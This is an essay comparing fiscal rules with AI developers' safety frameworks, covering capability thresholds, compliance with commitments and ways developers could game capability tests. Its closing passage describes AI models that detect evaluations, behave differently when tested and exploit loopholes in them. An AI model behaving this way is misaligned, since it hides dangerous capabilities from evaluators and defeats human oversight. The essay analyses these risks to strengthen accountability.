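But compute is only a rough proxy for danger. A model trained on virology papers can take as much compute as one trained on novels, and the figure for training compute leaves out improvements a developer makes later. The same amount of compute also produces a more capable model as methods improve. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which developers use three times as much compute each year and become three times as efficient at using it. If efficiency did improve at that rate, a developer could match a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations with 10²⁵ two years later. The models that fall below a fixed compute threshold would therefore become more dangerous over time. The EU's 60% debt limit has a similar flaw because the danger of a given debt depends on interest rates, but those can rise or fall, whereas training methods rarely get worse.

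A threshold that describes a capability is closer to the danger. If the worry is that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a threshold that describes such help will still make sense after training methods change. But it is hard to decide whether a model has reached it, and adding numbers to the description does not always help. Anthropic considers its threshold for models that take over AI research crossed if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute, a year at double the speed would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

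Someone would still have to judge how fast progress would have been without the AI models, and how much of the progress came from extra staff or chips. Economists face the same problem when they estimate a structural balance. Anthropic has reworded this threshold more than once and admits it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Compute is more useful for deciding which models to examine than for deciding which are dangerous. A threshold used this way can be crude as long as it is low enough to catch the cases that matter. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can still present evidence that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The EU's reformed fiscal rules use the 60% debt limit similarly. The limit helps determine which countries need a spending path, and an analysis of each country's debt determines how strict that path should be.

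### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a safety margin much like the one economists subtract from the highest sustainable debt. The company measured the margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in efficiency. It planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or every three months, and wanted the tests to give a warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold.

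Suppose a model trained with 100 units of effective compute showed no warning signs. With a sixfold buffer, no model should reach the threshold before 600 units, and the company would test again at 400. That would leave room for effective compute to grow by another half while the company ran its tests and prepared stronger safeguards. With a buffer smaller than fourfold, a model could cross the threshold between tests.

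Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in version 2.0, in October 2024. It said that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be, and that new research could make specific methods out of date. It also dropped a requirement to use 1% of compute on elicitation. Testers would instead match the effort they expected from people trying to misuse the model, and estimate informally how much its results would improve with more training and research. The company had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

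Anthropic had good reason to doubt the number. A finance ministry can use decades of data to estimate how far a recession might raise government debt. Anthropic had no comparable record of how dangerous capabilities grow with compute, and if one had appeared suddenly at 350 units, the buffer would have failed without anyone breaking a rule. But uncertainty is also a reason for a larger margin. In Eyraud and colleagues' method, greater volatility calls for a larger margin and therefore a lower debt ceiling. Anthropic could have kept a minimum buffer and required a larger one when the evidence was weak. Outsiders would then have had a figure to hold it to, even if a somewhat arbitrary one, as 60% is.

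### From a list of safeguards to a strong argument

Early versions of Anthropic's policy attached a list of required controls to each AI Safety Level, the company's name for a grade of protection. Version 2.0 replaced much of this detail with results that the safeguards had to achieve. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3 and removed its unconditional commitment to pause. It also stopped listing controls for future capabilities because it had found such lists "overly rigid".

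The new policy describes what a developer should be able to show. For a model that could help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic expects this to require safeguards that users cannot reliably get around and protection against opportunistic theft of the weights, but a developer may find another way to support the argument. At higher capability, the argument must also cover skilled and well-funded attackers, and eventually the developer's own employees and the AI models themselves.

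These are only recommendations. But if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it promises to delay development and deployment until it has such an argument. The promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

The change closely resembles the proposed move from fiscal rules to fiscal standards, though this comparison is an inference that Anthropic does not make itself. Blanchard and colleagues say nobody can foresee everything a debt rule would need to cover, and Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which tests or safeguards future models will need. Both would state the aim and leave the method open. A list of controls can also encourage a developer to keep ticking off each item even after attackers have found a way round them all.

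The fiscal proposal includes a common method and an independent judge, which AI developers do not yet have. Analysts can run the same kind of debt simulation for every country and compare the result with an agreed probability. Anthropic, by contrast, does not define how small a risk must be for an argument to count as strong, and it acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should ideally decide whether each developer's arguments are adequate, but for now its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision on Anthropic's own arguments. Blanchard and colleagues warn against this combination of a flexible standard and soft enforcement.

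By publishing regular Risk Reports, Anthropic gives outsiders something to criticise, much as New Zealand's governments do when they have to explain their budgets. But most of the harm from a misused model would fall on other people, which makes a developer more like a euro-area government than New Zealand's. Publishing its reasons is therefore unlikely to be enough.

| Form of limit | Case for it | Case against it | What a judge needs |
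|---|---|---|---|
| A number, such as debt of 60% of GDP or 10²⁶ operations | Clear in advance and cheap to check | May have little to do with the danger, and dates quickly | Reliable records and a settled way of counting |
| A described capability, such as help with a biological weapon | Stays close to the harm as technology changes | People can disagree about whether a model has reached it | Access to the model, skilled testers and knowledge of how attackers work |
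| A list of safeguards | Outsiders can see what is missing | May leave gaps, or require controls that no longer help | Access to the systems, and tests that the controls work |
| A standard, such as prudent debt or a strong argument for safety | Can take account of all the evidence, including new risks | Easy to stretch if the developer judges itself | Expertise, full access to the evidence and the independence to say no |

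One advantage of requiring a strong argument instead of a capability threshold is that the developer has to prove its case. If a threshold is vague and the tests are inconclusive, a developer can say that nobody has shown its model to be dangerous. When it has to argue that the model is safe, inconclusive tests count against it, just as uncertainty about the economy counts against a country that has to show its debt is very likely to be sustainable. The developer loses that benefit of the doubt only if someone else decides whether the argument is good enough. Until there is such a judge, a developer could keep a few numerical minimum requirements, such as the smallest permitted buffer or a fixed deadline for tests, and use the argument to justify anything beyond them.

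## How often fiscal rules and developers' commitments are kept

Governments keep their fiscal rules a little more than half the time, though the rate depends on what counts as keeping them. There is much less evidence about AI developers, and most of it concerns what their frameworks promise rather than whether developers have kept those promises.

### Three ways to count compliance

Alonso and colleagues give several reasons why a deficit above the limit does not always mean that a government has broken its rule. Countries measure the deficit differently, and some, including Costa Rica, Brazil and Poland, exclude certain public bodies or types of spending. Countries that limit the structural balance have no agreed way to calculate it. Some use statistical formulas, while Chile and Colombia rely on panels of experts. In the United Kingdom the limit applies to a future year, so a government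 can be over it today without breaking the rule. An escape clause may be in force. Some rules also require a government to publish information or follow a plan, and the deficit alone does not show whether it did.

The IMF's economists measure compliance with fiscal rules in three ways. Under the raw measure, a country fails in any year when its deficit or debt is above the limit, whatever the reason. Under the adjusted measure, a year with an active escape clause or suspension counts as compliant. The third measure is the official assessment by the country's own authorities, a supranational body or the IMF team that follows the country.

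Suppose a country has a deficit limit of 3% of GDP. Over the same five years, its compliance rate could be 20%, 60% or 80%:

| Year | Deficit | What happened | Raw measure | Adjusted measure | Official assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Normal year | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 2 | 8% | Pandemic, with an escape clause in force | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| 3 | 6% | Escape clause still in force | Broken | Kept | Kept |
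| 4 | 4% | Clause has expired, but the government is on an agreed path back to 3% | Broken | Broken | Kept |
| 5 | 4% | Government leaves the agreed path | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Compliance rate | | | 20% | 60% | 80% |

The raw rate shows how the public finances turned out, and the adjusted rate shows whether the government stayed within what the rule allowed. An official assessment can also consider plans and procedures, but it is the easiest of the three to distort, particularly when a government assesses itself. Alonso and colleagues find that the three measures are highly correlated. They can diverge on debt rules, because many rich countries treat the debt limit as a medium-term goal and may count as compliant while they are still above it.

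### The fiscal record

On the raw measure, countries exceeded their deficit limits 47% of the time between 2004 and 2024, and their debt limits 44% of the time. Compliance was therefore 53% and 56%, slightly below the average of about 60% that Acalin and colleagues report. The pandemic explains only part of these breaches. From 2009 to 2019, about 20% of advanced economies and 40% of emerging ones exceeded their deficit limits. About 60% of advanced economies exceeded their debt limits in those years, when very low interest rates made debt easier to carry.

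In 2020 more than 80% of countries with a deficit limit exceeded it, many of them legally, under escape clauses. Four years after the pandemic, according to Acalin and colleagues, about 40% of advanced economies and 60% of emerging and developing ones were still above their deficit limits, by a median of 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points of GDP. In most countries debt was also above its ceiling, by an average of 25 percentage points of GDP. For a country with a GDP of €500 billion, that would mean borrowing €10 billion to €12.5 billion a year over the deficit limit and holding €125 billion of debt over the ceiling.

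Breaches tend to last. Alonso and colleagues estimate that when a country is above its deficit limit, 58% of its deviation from its own average deficit carries over to the next year. If a country's deficit is normally right at the limit and it overshoots by 1.9 points, a typical amount, it would still be 1.1 points over after one year and 0.2 points over after four. For debt the figure is 87%, so a country 25 points above its ceiling would still be about 6 points above it after ten years. An average compliance rate of 60% therefore reflects a mix of governments that keep their rules most of the time and governments that stay in breach for years, rather than every government breaking its rules four years in ten.

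EU members vary in this way. The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, which advises the European Commission, has scored their compliance with four rules for every year since 1998. The rules cover the deficit, debt, the structural balance and spending growth. Average compliance is just over 50%, but it ranges from two-thirds or more in countries such as Sweden and Denmark to a third or less in France, Italy, Greece and Portugal.

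Compliance with the deficit and debt limits also rises in booms, when tax receipts and GDP grow without any effort from the government. In 2007, just before the financial crisis, more than 80% of member states met those limits, but few of them kept their spending in line with the economy's long-run growth, which would have been a better predictor of the trouble that followed. Much the same happened before the pandemic.

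A good record in easy years is therefore weak evidence of compliance in hard ones, especially for AI developers. Until a developer's model reaches a threshold, the promise to add safeguards requires little of it. The developer could comply perfectly for years without anyone learning whether it would keep the promise once doing so became burdensome.

*When and why do countries break their national fiscal rules?* (Reuter, 2017) covers 51 national rules in 20 EU countries between 1995 and 2015. Reuter turned each rule into a formula, such as a budget balance of at least zero, and checked it against EU statistics for each year, without allowing for escape clauses. Governments complied about 50% of the time. Some of the failures may not have looked like failures when they happened, because statisticians often revise the figures later.

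Reuter also found significantly higher compliance with rules that parties had set out in coalition agreements. Parties that negotiate a limit for their own term may simply choose one they expect to meet, whereas a law also binds later governments that never agreed to it. The higher compliance therefore does not show that informal promises are stronger than laws. Developers likewise write the frameworks they have to follow, so a high rate of compliance with voluntary AI commitments might only mean that they had promised little.

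### Whether the rules change anything

A government that would have run a 2% deficit anyway complies with a 3% limit, but the limit hasn't affected its borrowing. If the same limit leads another government to run a 4% deficit instead of 6%, that government has broken the rule but still borrowed less because of it. Reuter (2015), in *National numerical fiscal rules*, studied this possibility for 23 rules in 11 EU countries by tracking how the gap between each budget figure and its limit changed. He later summarized the result by saying that governments may not need to comply with a rule for it to have economic effects.

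To measure a fiscal rule's effect, economists have to estimate what a government would have done without it. That is hard because cautious governments are more likely to adopt a rule. Suppose ten cautious countries would run deficits of 1% of GDP with or without a rule, and ten less cautious ones would run deficits of 4%. If only the cautious countries adopt a rule, their deficits will be three percentage points lower than the others', even though the rule had no effect.

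When governments adopt a rule can also distort estimates of its effect. Potrafke points out that some governments adopt or tighten a rule because their deficits have become large, which makes rules look less effective than they are. Others wait until deficits are small and the rule is easy to keep, which makes rules look more effective than they are.

Caselli and Reynaud (2019), in *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Better Fiscal Balances?*, tried to address these problems with data on 142 countries from 1985 to 2015. In their simplest comparison, which allowed for lasting differences between countries, countries with a fiscal rule had budget balances 1.36% of GDP higher. When they also allowed for worldwide shocks and each country's recent deficits, the difference fell to 0.8% of GDP.

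They then looked for something that makes a country more likely to adopt a rule but does not otherwise affect its budget, and chose the number of neighbouring countries with a rule. Governments copy one another, as Germany did when it modelled its constitutional "debt brake" on Switzerland's. If rules themselves improve budgets, countries that adopt one because their neighbours did should also end up with smaller deficits.

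With this method, which economists call instrumental variables, the estimated effect was slightly larger than before but no longer statistically significant. It was so imprecise that chance could explain it, which does not show that the rules have no effect. The method also assumes that a neighbour's rule does not affect the budget in some other way, such as through trade. Caselli and Reynaud got similar results when they allowed for trade and regional growth, though no test can fully confirm the assumption.

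A rule's design seemed to matter more than whether a country had a rule at all. Caselli and Reynaud used an index that scores rules higher for features such as a firm legal basis, independent monitoring and a correction mechanism. Moving from a rule near the bottom quarter of the index to one near the top quarter improved the budget balance by about 0.6% of GDP. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out European countries, which tend to have the strongest rules.

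Other studies share the weakness of the simple comparisons. Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter (2018), in *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?*, combined the results of 30 of them. Taken at face value, the studies show that rules restrain governments. But the effect fell below the usual level of statistical significance once they took into account bias from the way countries come to adopt rules and from selective publication. In an earlier version of the paper (2016), they reported that journal articles were more likely than working papers to contain significant results in favour of rules.

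Potrafke's survey is more favourable. He concludes that rules reduce deficits, spending and borrowing costs, and that findings are fairly uniform across more and less rigorous studies. He received financial support from the Initiative New Social Market Economy, an employer-funded German advocacy group. Some of his best evidence comes from the Italian towns, which, unlike developers, did not choose their own rules.

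Economists also disagree about how well the strongest kind of national rule, one written into the constitution, works. Asatryan, Castellón and Stratmann (2016) used records going back to the nineteenth century and found that constitutional balanced-budget rules lowered government debt by about 11 percentage points of GDP on average. López-Villavicencio (2024), studying the EU, found that countries with such a rule did no better than those that merely complied with the budget balance rule.

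A well-designed fiscal rule probably improves a government's finances somewhat, but just having a rule may do little. Similarly, the existence of a frontier safety framework is poor evidence that it has changed what a developer does. Three companies may have added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 because of their frameworks, but fear of lawsuits or bad publicity could have led them to do the same.

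### Good promises and kept promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the text of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For example, a company earns marks for stating the maximum risk it is willing to accept. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the practice and 100% if it covers the practice to the highest standard. Saying that the company "may" do something earns less than saying that it will.

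Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the demanding standard only partly explains the low marks. The scores involve some judgement, and the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, had contributed to G42's framework, which came third. The researchers graded the version of Anthropic's policy in force before its February 2026 rewrite.

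Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of the frameworks, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework, or score badly and still run careful tests that it never wrote into its policy. They give xAI as an example of poor follow-through. Its framework committed it to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. xAI's score of 16% does not reflect that omission.

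The two can even move in opposite directions, because a developer that makes precise promises will have more breaches to admit than one whose vague promises are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic, which had the highest score, has published a list of its own failures.

Anthropic (2023) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024, when it replaced the first version, it used the log to report four ways in which it had fallen short:

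- It finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation.
- It changed its tests of how well a model can act on its own without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring.
- Some of its tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
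- In one area, it had not specifically designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, but they were not equally serious. A three-day delay is trivial, whereas weak elicitation could keep a developer from noticing that its model had reached a threshold. Anthropic thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models, but it was judging its own tests. Economists can say whether a deficit was half a point or five points over the limit, but a count of four shortfalls doesn't show how large each one was.

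The company concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance and a more flexible policy. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, so the same three-day delay would no longer be a breach. In 2026 it also expanded the channels for employees to report suspected breaches and gave them a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

In the IMF's terms, Anthropic's review was an official assessment by the party bound by the rule, but it is still more useful than publishing nothing. A developer that publishes no list of its breaches has not shown that it complied any better, and if researchers ranked companies by the number of breaches they admitted, companies would soon stop admitting them.

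Sometimes even the developer struggles to tell whether a commitment applies. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. If it had, the company's policy would have required it to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic said that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. It is easier for outsiders to check that Anthropic published the report than to check whether it was right about the threshold.

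The closest thing to an industry-wide compliance rate comes from the promise companies made around the Seoul summit to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues list twelve companies that kept it and six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. That two-thirds rate is close to the fiscal average, but publishing a document is much easier than delaying a profitable model. The rate also doesn't account for lateness. xAI released the final version of its framework in August 2025, though the deadline was February.

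### What a compliance dataset would need

Economists can calculate a compliance rate because they have the text of each rule and a figure for each country and year. A dataset for AI developers would need equivalents:

| What to record | Where economists find it | What outsiders have for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| The promise in force on a given date | Laws, treaties and political agreements | Published frameworks, some of them vague |
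| Every occasion on which the promise applied | One observation per country per year | Public releases, but no complete list of models that companies use internally |
| Whether the model reached the threshold | Deficit and debt statistics | Mostly the developer's account of its own tests |
| The action required and the deadline | The limit, or an agreed path back to it | Specific steps in some cases, broad aims in others |
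| What the developer did, and the size of any shortfall | Percentage points of GDP above the limit | Publication dates, but no common measure of safeguards |
| Any exception the developer used | Records of active escape clauses | Whatever the developer discloses |
| Who judged compliance, and the developer's reply | Government, supranational and IMF assessments | Usually the developer's own verdict |

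The list of occasions when a commitment applied is easy to overlook, because critics notice broken promises but few people report the ones a company keeps. Without a complete list, nobody can tell whether Anthropic's four shortfalls were out of ten obligations or four hundred.

Reuter left out fiscal rules that set no quantifiable target. If researchers did the same for AI, they would exclude most capability thresholds but still count dated promises, such as Anthropic's schedule for Risk Reports. Anyone could start checking these promises now, but they are also among the easiest to keep. Researchers should therefore report them separately from promises to strengthen safeguards or hold back a model, because a single average would make developers look more reliable than they are.

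The dates for OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra are public. The hardest entry to fill in would be whether the safeguards were sufficient. The dataset would need a judgement from someone outside OpenAI with enough access to test them, or the entry would be only the company's opinion.

Even a complete dataset would not show whether frameworks make developers more careful. Caselli and Reynaud had three decades of data on 142 countries and still could not measure the effect of an average fiscal rule precisely. Only about a dozen developers have frameworks, and those without one, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, differ from them in many other ways. Records of individual decisions would probably be more informative. If a company's internal documents showed that it delayed a model's release from March to June only because its framework required stronger safeguards, that would be good evidence that the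 framework had made a difference.

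## Staying under a limit by changing the measurement

Compliance rates depend on the deficits and debts that governments report. Suppose a government is heading for a deficit of 5% of GDP under a 3% limit. It can cut spending or raise taxes, exceed the limit openly, or spend the money and record some of it as something other than spending. Economists call the last option creative accounting, meaning bookkeeping that improves the reported figure without improving the underlying finances.

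An AI developer whose model is close to a capability threshold has much the same choice. It can strengthen its safeguards, go ahead without them and admit it, or test the model in a way that produces a result below the threshold.

### Cutting and hiding

Milesi-Ferretti (2000), in *Good, Bad or Ugly?*, models a government whose fiscal rule applies to measured figures, which can differ from the true ones. The government is penalized if it breaks the rule, and penalized separately if it is caught using creative accounting. Its chance of getting caught depends on how much it hides and how transparent its budget is. In the model, the government usually makes some real cuts and hides the rest of the excess.

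A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how the mixture changes. The government wants to take 2% of GDP off its reported deficit. Let *c* be the rate at which the political cost of cuts grows as they get deeper, and *h* the rate at which the expected cost of getting caught grows as the government hides more. It does best when the next euro of cuts would cost it as much as the next euro of hiding, which gives:

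real cuts = 2% of GDP × h / (c + h)

| Situation | c | h | Real cuts | Hidden borrowing | Actual borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque budget | 3 | 1 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Transparent budget | 3 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Opaque budget in a recession | 9 | 1 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| Transparent budget in a recession | 9 | 9 | 1% | 1% | 4% |

In all four cases the government reports a deficit of exactly 3%, so an economist counting breaches would find none. The rule still does some good in each case, because actual borrowing is always below 5%. But in normal years it does three times as much good if the budget is transparent.

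Heavier penalties for breaking the rule are a poor substitute for transparency. If the government could also choose to exceed the limit openly, a heavier penalty would make it do less of that and instead cut more and hide more. A law that fined AI developers for crossing a threshold without adequate safeguards would have the same weakness unless someone improved the tests.

Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, also conclude from the model that someone who expects creative accounting should probably set a stricter limit from the start. They add that more transparency helps only up to a point, because a rigid rule can stop a government from borrowing when it should in a recession, and creative accounting gives it a way around the rule. A threshold that catches harmless models would give developers a similar excuse for avoiding it. Correcting such a threshold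 openly would be better than letting testers work around it.

### The trace that hidden borrowing leaves

Governments find it hard to hide borrowing completely, because they publish both a deficit and a debt, and the two have to fit together:

change in debt = deficit + stock-flow adjustment

The stock-flow adjustment is the change in a government's debt minus its reported deficit. Suppose a country with a GDP of €500 billion reports a deficit of €14.5 billion, or 2.9% of GDP, just inside the EU's limit. If its debt rises by €25 billion, or 5% of GDP, over the same year, the adjustment is €10.5 billion, or 2.1% of GDP.

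Suppose the accounts show where the €10.5 billion went. The government put €2.5 billion into a pension reserve fund, and a fall in its currency added €2 billion to the value of its foreign debts. The government spent the other €6 billion on shares in the state railway. Buying shares doesn't add to the deficit, because the government has exchanged money for something it can sell. But if the railway loses money every year and will never pay a dividend, the €6 billion was really a subsidy. Recording it as one would raise the deficit to €20.5 billion, or 4.1% of GDP.

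Portugal's government classified regular subsidies to public companies as share purchases and refused to give Eurostat, the EU's statistical agency, information about them. *It Isn't Just about Greece* (Alt, Lassen and Wehner, 2014) describes the dispute in 2002, an election year, over about €7.4 billion that the government had paid to seven of these companies, including the Lisbon metro.

Greece went further and left some spending out of its accounts. Under EU rules, a government should record equipment when the supplier delivers it, even if the government pays later. In 2004 Eurostat's auditors found that Greece had been under-recording its military spending for several years. Whether weapons were delivered is a matter of fact, whereas deciding whether a share purchase is really a subsidy involves judging what the company is worth.

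Many adjustments are legitimate. If a government sells a bond for €90 and must repay €110, it has €90 to spend but its recorded debt goes up by €110. The €20 difference is an adjustment, and it disappears over the life of the bond as the government records the interest. Differences in timing also tend to cancel out. A government may count the income from a sale of telecoms licences in one year and use the cash to pay off debt in the next.

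Adjustments that add to debt year after year are more suspicious, but even these can have a good explanation. Von Hagen and Wolff compared each EU country's debt in 2003 with what its reported deficits since 1980 (later for a few countries) would imply. Greece's debt exceeded the implied amount by 43% of GDP, and Germany's by 15%. The largest gap, 64%, was in Finland, which had been running surpluses and using the money to buy assets instead of paying off its debt. Someone who judged countries only by the size of the gap would therefore have wrongly suspected Finland most.

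### European governments under the 3% limit

Von Hagen and Wolff tested whether the EU's rules caused creative accounting by comparing adjustments with deficits in 15 countries. Adjustments that are accidents of bookkeeping should have little to do with the size of the deficit, but governments that hide borrowing should have large adjustments in years when they report small deficits. From 1980 to 1997 the correlation was close to zero, at −0.03. From 1998 to 2003, after the EU's rules became binding, it was −0.53.

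Countries like Finland could have produced some of that pattern, since a government that buys assets with a surplus also has a low deficit and a large adjustment. But the pattern remained when the researchers left out Finland, Sweden and Luxembourg. Among country-years with a deficit, each extra percentage point of adjustment went with a reported deficit about 0.6 points lower when debt was on course to rise by more than 3% of GDP, and they found no significant link otherwise. So governments that would otherwise have broken the limit seem to have started using the adjustments to stay under it. The rules had been in force for only six years, though, and the estimates are imprecise.

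Alt and colleagues tested whether transparency mattered, using data on 14 EU countries from 1990 to 2007. They scored each country on how fully it disclosed its finances, including whether independent auditors checked the accounts. The EU's rules raised adjustments by about 4% of GDP in a country as opaque as Greece, but had no significant effect in more transparent countries. Adjustments also grew with each year closer to an election, by about 1% of GDP at Greece's level of transparency and about 0.5% at the level of Italy and Portugal. This effect disappeared in more open countries.

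This fits Milesi-Ferretti's model well, and the pattern held when Greece was left out. But the data included only one transparency score for each country, so the study compared more transparent countries with less transparent ones, not the same country before and after it became more transparent. Transparent countries may also have stronger courts or a more inquisitive press.

Governments use different kinds of creative accounting depending on whether the limit is on the deficit or the debt. Across 27 EU countries between 1998 and 2012, strict national deficit limits were associated with larger stock-flow adjustments, which are changes in debt that the deficit doesn't explain. Strict debt limits were associated with smaller ones. A deficit limit gives a government reason to record borrowing in its debt but not in its deficit. Under a debt limit, it can sell assets to reduce its recorded debt,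 although this doesn't make it any richer.

### Forecasts that improve on paper

Governments plan budgets before they know how much tax they will collect, so they can also stay under a limit by making optimistic forecasts. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) found that official forecasts in 17 European countries were too optimistic by an average of 0.5% of GDP one year ahead and 2.4% three years ahead.

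Governments with deficits were especially optimistic in their forecasts. The estimates imply that a government with a deficit of 4% of GDP, in an economy running at its normal level, would typically forecast a deficit of 2.9% for the following year but end up with 3.9%. Before the 2008 financial crisis, euro-area governments only once forecast a deficit above 3% two years ahead, though actual deficits exceeded 3% much more often.

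The bias was largest among euro members that were already over the limit. The optimistic bias in their one-year forecasts was larger, by 1.7% of GDP, than in those of European countries outside the euro with deficits above 3%. For a country with a GDP of €500 billion, that difference is €8.5 billion. It is less clear whether the 3% limit itself caused the difference. When Frankel and Schreger also allowed euro members' optimism to grow steadily with the size of their deficits, they could no longer detect a separate jump at 3%.

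They describe this optimistic forecasting as wishful thinking, which need not involve lying. An official who picks the most hopeful of several reasonable growth forecasts may well believe it. Forecast errors also create no stock-flow adjustment, because the government accurately reports the disappointing result a year later, after it has passed the budget.

### Bunching at 3%

If governments manipulated their figures to get just under the limit, many should report deficits of 2.8% or 2.9% and few should report 3.1%. Economists call such a cluster bunching, and tax researchers use it to find people who adjust their incomes to stay in a lower tax band.

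In *Bunching at 3 Percent*, Caselli and Wingender (2018) looked for deficits clustered at the 3% limit among EU members and candidates between 1970 and 2017. They compared deficits under the rule with an estimate of what similar countries would have reported without it. To make the comparison fair, they gave more weight to countries without the rule whose debt, income and other characteristics made them likely to adopt it.

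The study found about 20% more observations around the limit than expected without the rule. But the cluster was wide, running from a deficit of 4.3% of GDP to a surplus of 3.3%. More than 80% of the extra observations came from countries that would otherwise have had larger deficits. At the high-deficit end, the rule improved the reported balance by about 3% of GDP.

That looks more like a rule reducing large deficits than governments trimming the last tenth of a point. It is some of the better evidence for fiscal rules, because it suggests that they helped even in countries that never got below 3%. However, Caselli and Wingender used reported deficits, so they could not separate real cuts from spending moved elsewhere in the accounts. Governments probably did some of both, as in Milesi-Ferretti's model.

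### How a developer could get a low result

Each of these devices has a counterpart in the testing of AI models. The parallels are inferences about how a developer could end up with a result below its threshold, not evidence that any company has deliberately arranged one.

Weak elicitation resembles leaving a delivery out of the books, since the capability exists but does not appear in the results. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts and recognise a success has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that tests one attempt per task would report 20%. Some of the tests that Anthropic reviewed in October 2024 lacked basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts.

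A developer can also choose tests that a dangerous model would fail. If a biology test requires twelve laboratory steps without a mistake, a model that gets eleven right will fail, even though a student might be able to correct the twelfth. As with the Portuguese share purchases, each result may be accurate but put in the wrong category.

Timing can also keep a measurement under a limit. In 1996 Belgium carried out a bookkeeping operation to show the falling debt it needed to qualify for the euro. A developer might test a model in March, train it further in April and release it in May. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, so the timing of tests matters more than it used to. A test run before that work may measure a much weaker model than the one customers get.

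Some models may never be tested because a framework doesn't cover them, just as some government borrowing falls outside debt limits. Von Hagen and Wolff cite research on American states where limits on official debt led politicians to borrow through public authorities that the limits did not cover. Germany has also kept large debts in funds outside its main budget. A framework that requires tests only before a public release would leave out a model that a company's engineers had been using for months. It might also leave out a specialised version for a few customers, or a copy without the usual safeguards.

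Finally, someone has to interpret the test results. If the results are unclear and finding that the model has crossed a threshold would delay its release, the people deciding have the same incentive to be optimistic as a finance minister whose 4% deficit is over the limit.

### Gaming and honest uncertainty

A low test result may be an honest mistake. Testers run out of time, and people find new ways to draw out a model's capabilities after testing ends. Outsiders can rarely know anyone's motives, but they can look for circumstances that an honest mistake would not explain.

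| What the developer did | Possible honest explanation | What would make gaming more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Made little effort at elicitation | The testers did not know of a better technique | The company used that technique when advertising the model |
| Dropped a test | Models had become too good for it to be informative | The company dropped it after a high score and added nothing harder |
| Tested an early version | Testing takes weeks and had to start somewhere | The company trained the model much further and did not test it again |
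| Left out internal use | It wrote the framework when staff made little use of new models | It kept a model internal because a release would have triggered tests |
| Judged that the model was below the threshold | The evidence pointed both ways | Its past mistakes were nearly all in the same direction |

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. This decision belongs in the last row. Anthropic admitted that such decisions had become harder and more subjective.

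This was probably honest uncertainty, since a company trying to hide that its model had crossed the threshold would have little reason to announce that it was struggling to rule this out. Anthropic published its sabotage report anyway, so the decision mattered less in practice than it might have. The same judgement would deserve more suspicion if deciding that the model was below the threshold had let the company avoid a long delay.

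Admitting uncertainty does not remove bias. Anthropic's staff were judging their own company's model, and they may have been sincere but still biased, as the finance officials whom Frankel and Schreger studied may also have been. A single decision cannot show whether a developer leans towards the convenient answer, but a series of decisions could if the developer stated its confidence each time. If it declares ten models to be below a threshold, each with 90% confidence, it should expect to be wrong about once. If later evidence shows that four of them had reached the threshold, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because the chance of four or more errors is about 1%, assuming that the errors are independent.

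Few people would want to wait for four dangerous models before learning that a developer is biased. For the most serious risks, it makes more sense to require the safeguards whenever the developer cannot rule out that its model has reached the threshold, as several companies did with biological weapons in 2025. The developer must then apply the safeguards when a result is uncertain, so it has a reason to pay for better tests. It also has a reason to claim it is certain the model is below the threshold, so someone else needs to see the evidence.

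### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a deficit stays the same whether or not an auditor is looking at it. A developer could therefore test a model diligently, report everything and still get the wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues say that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

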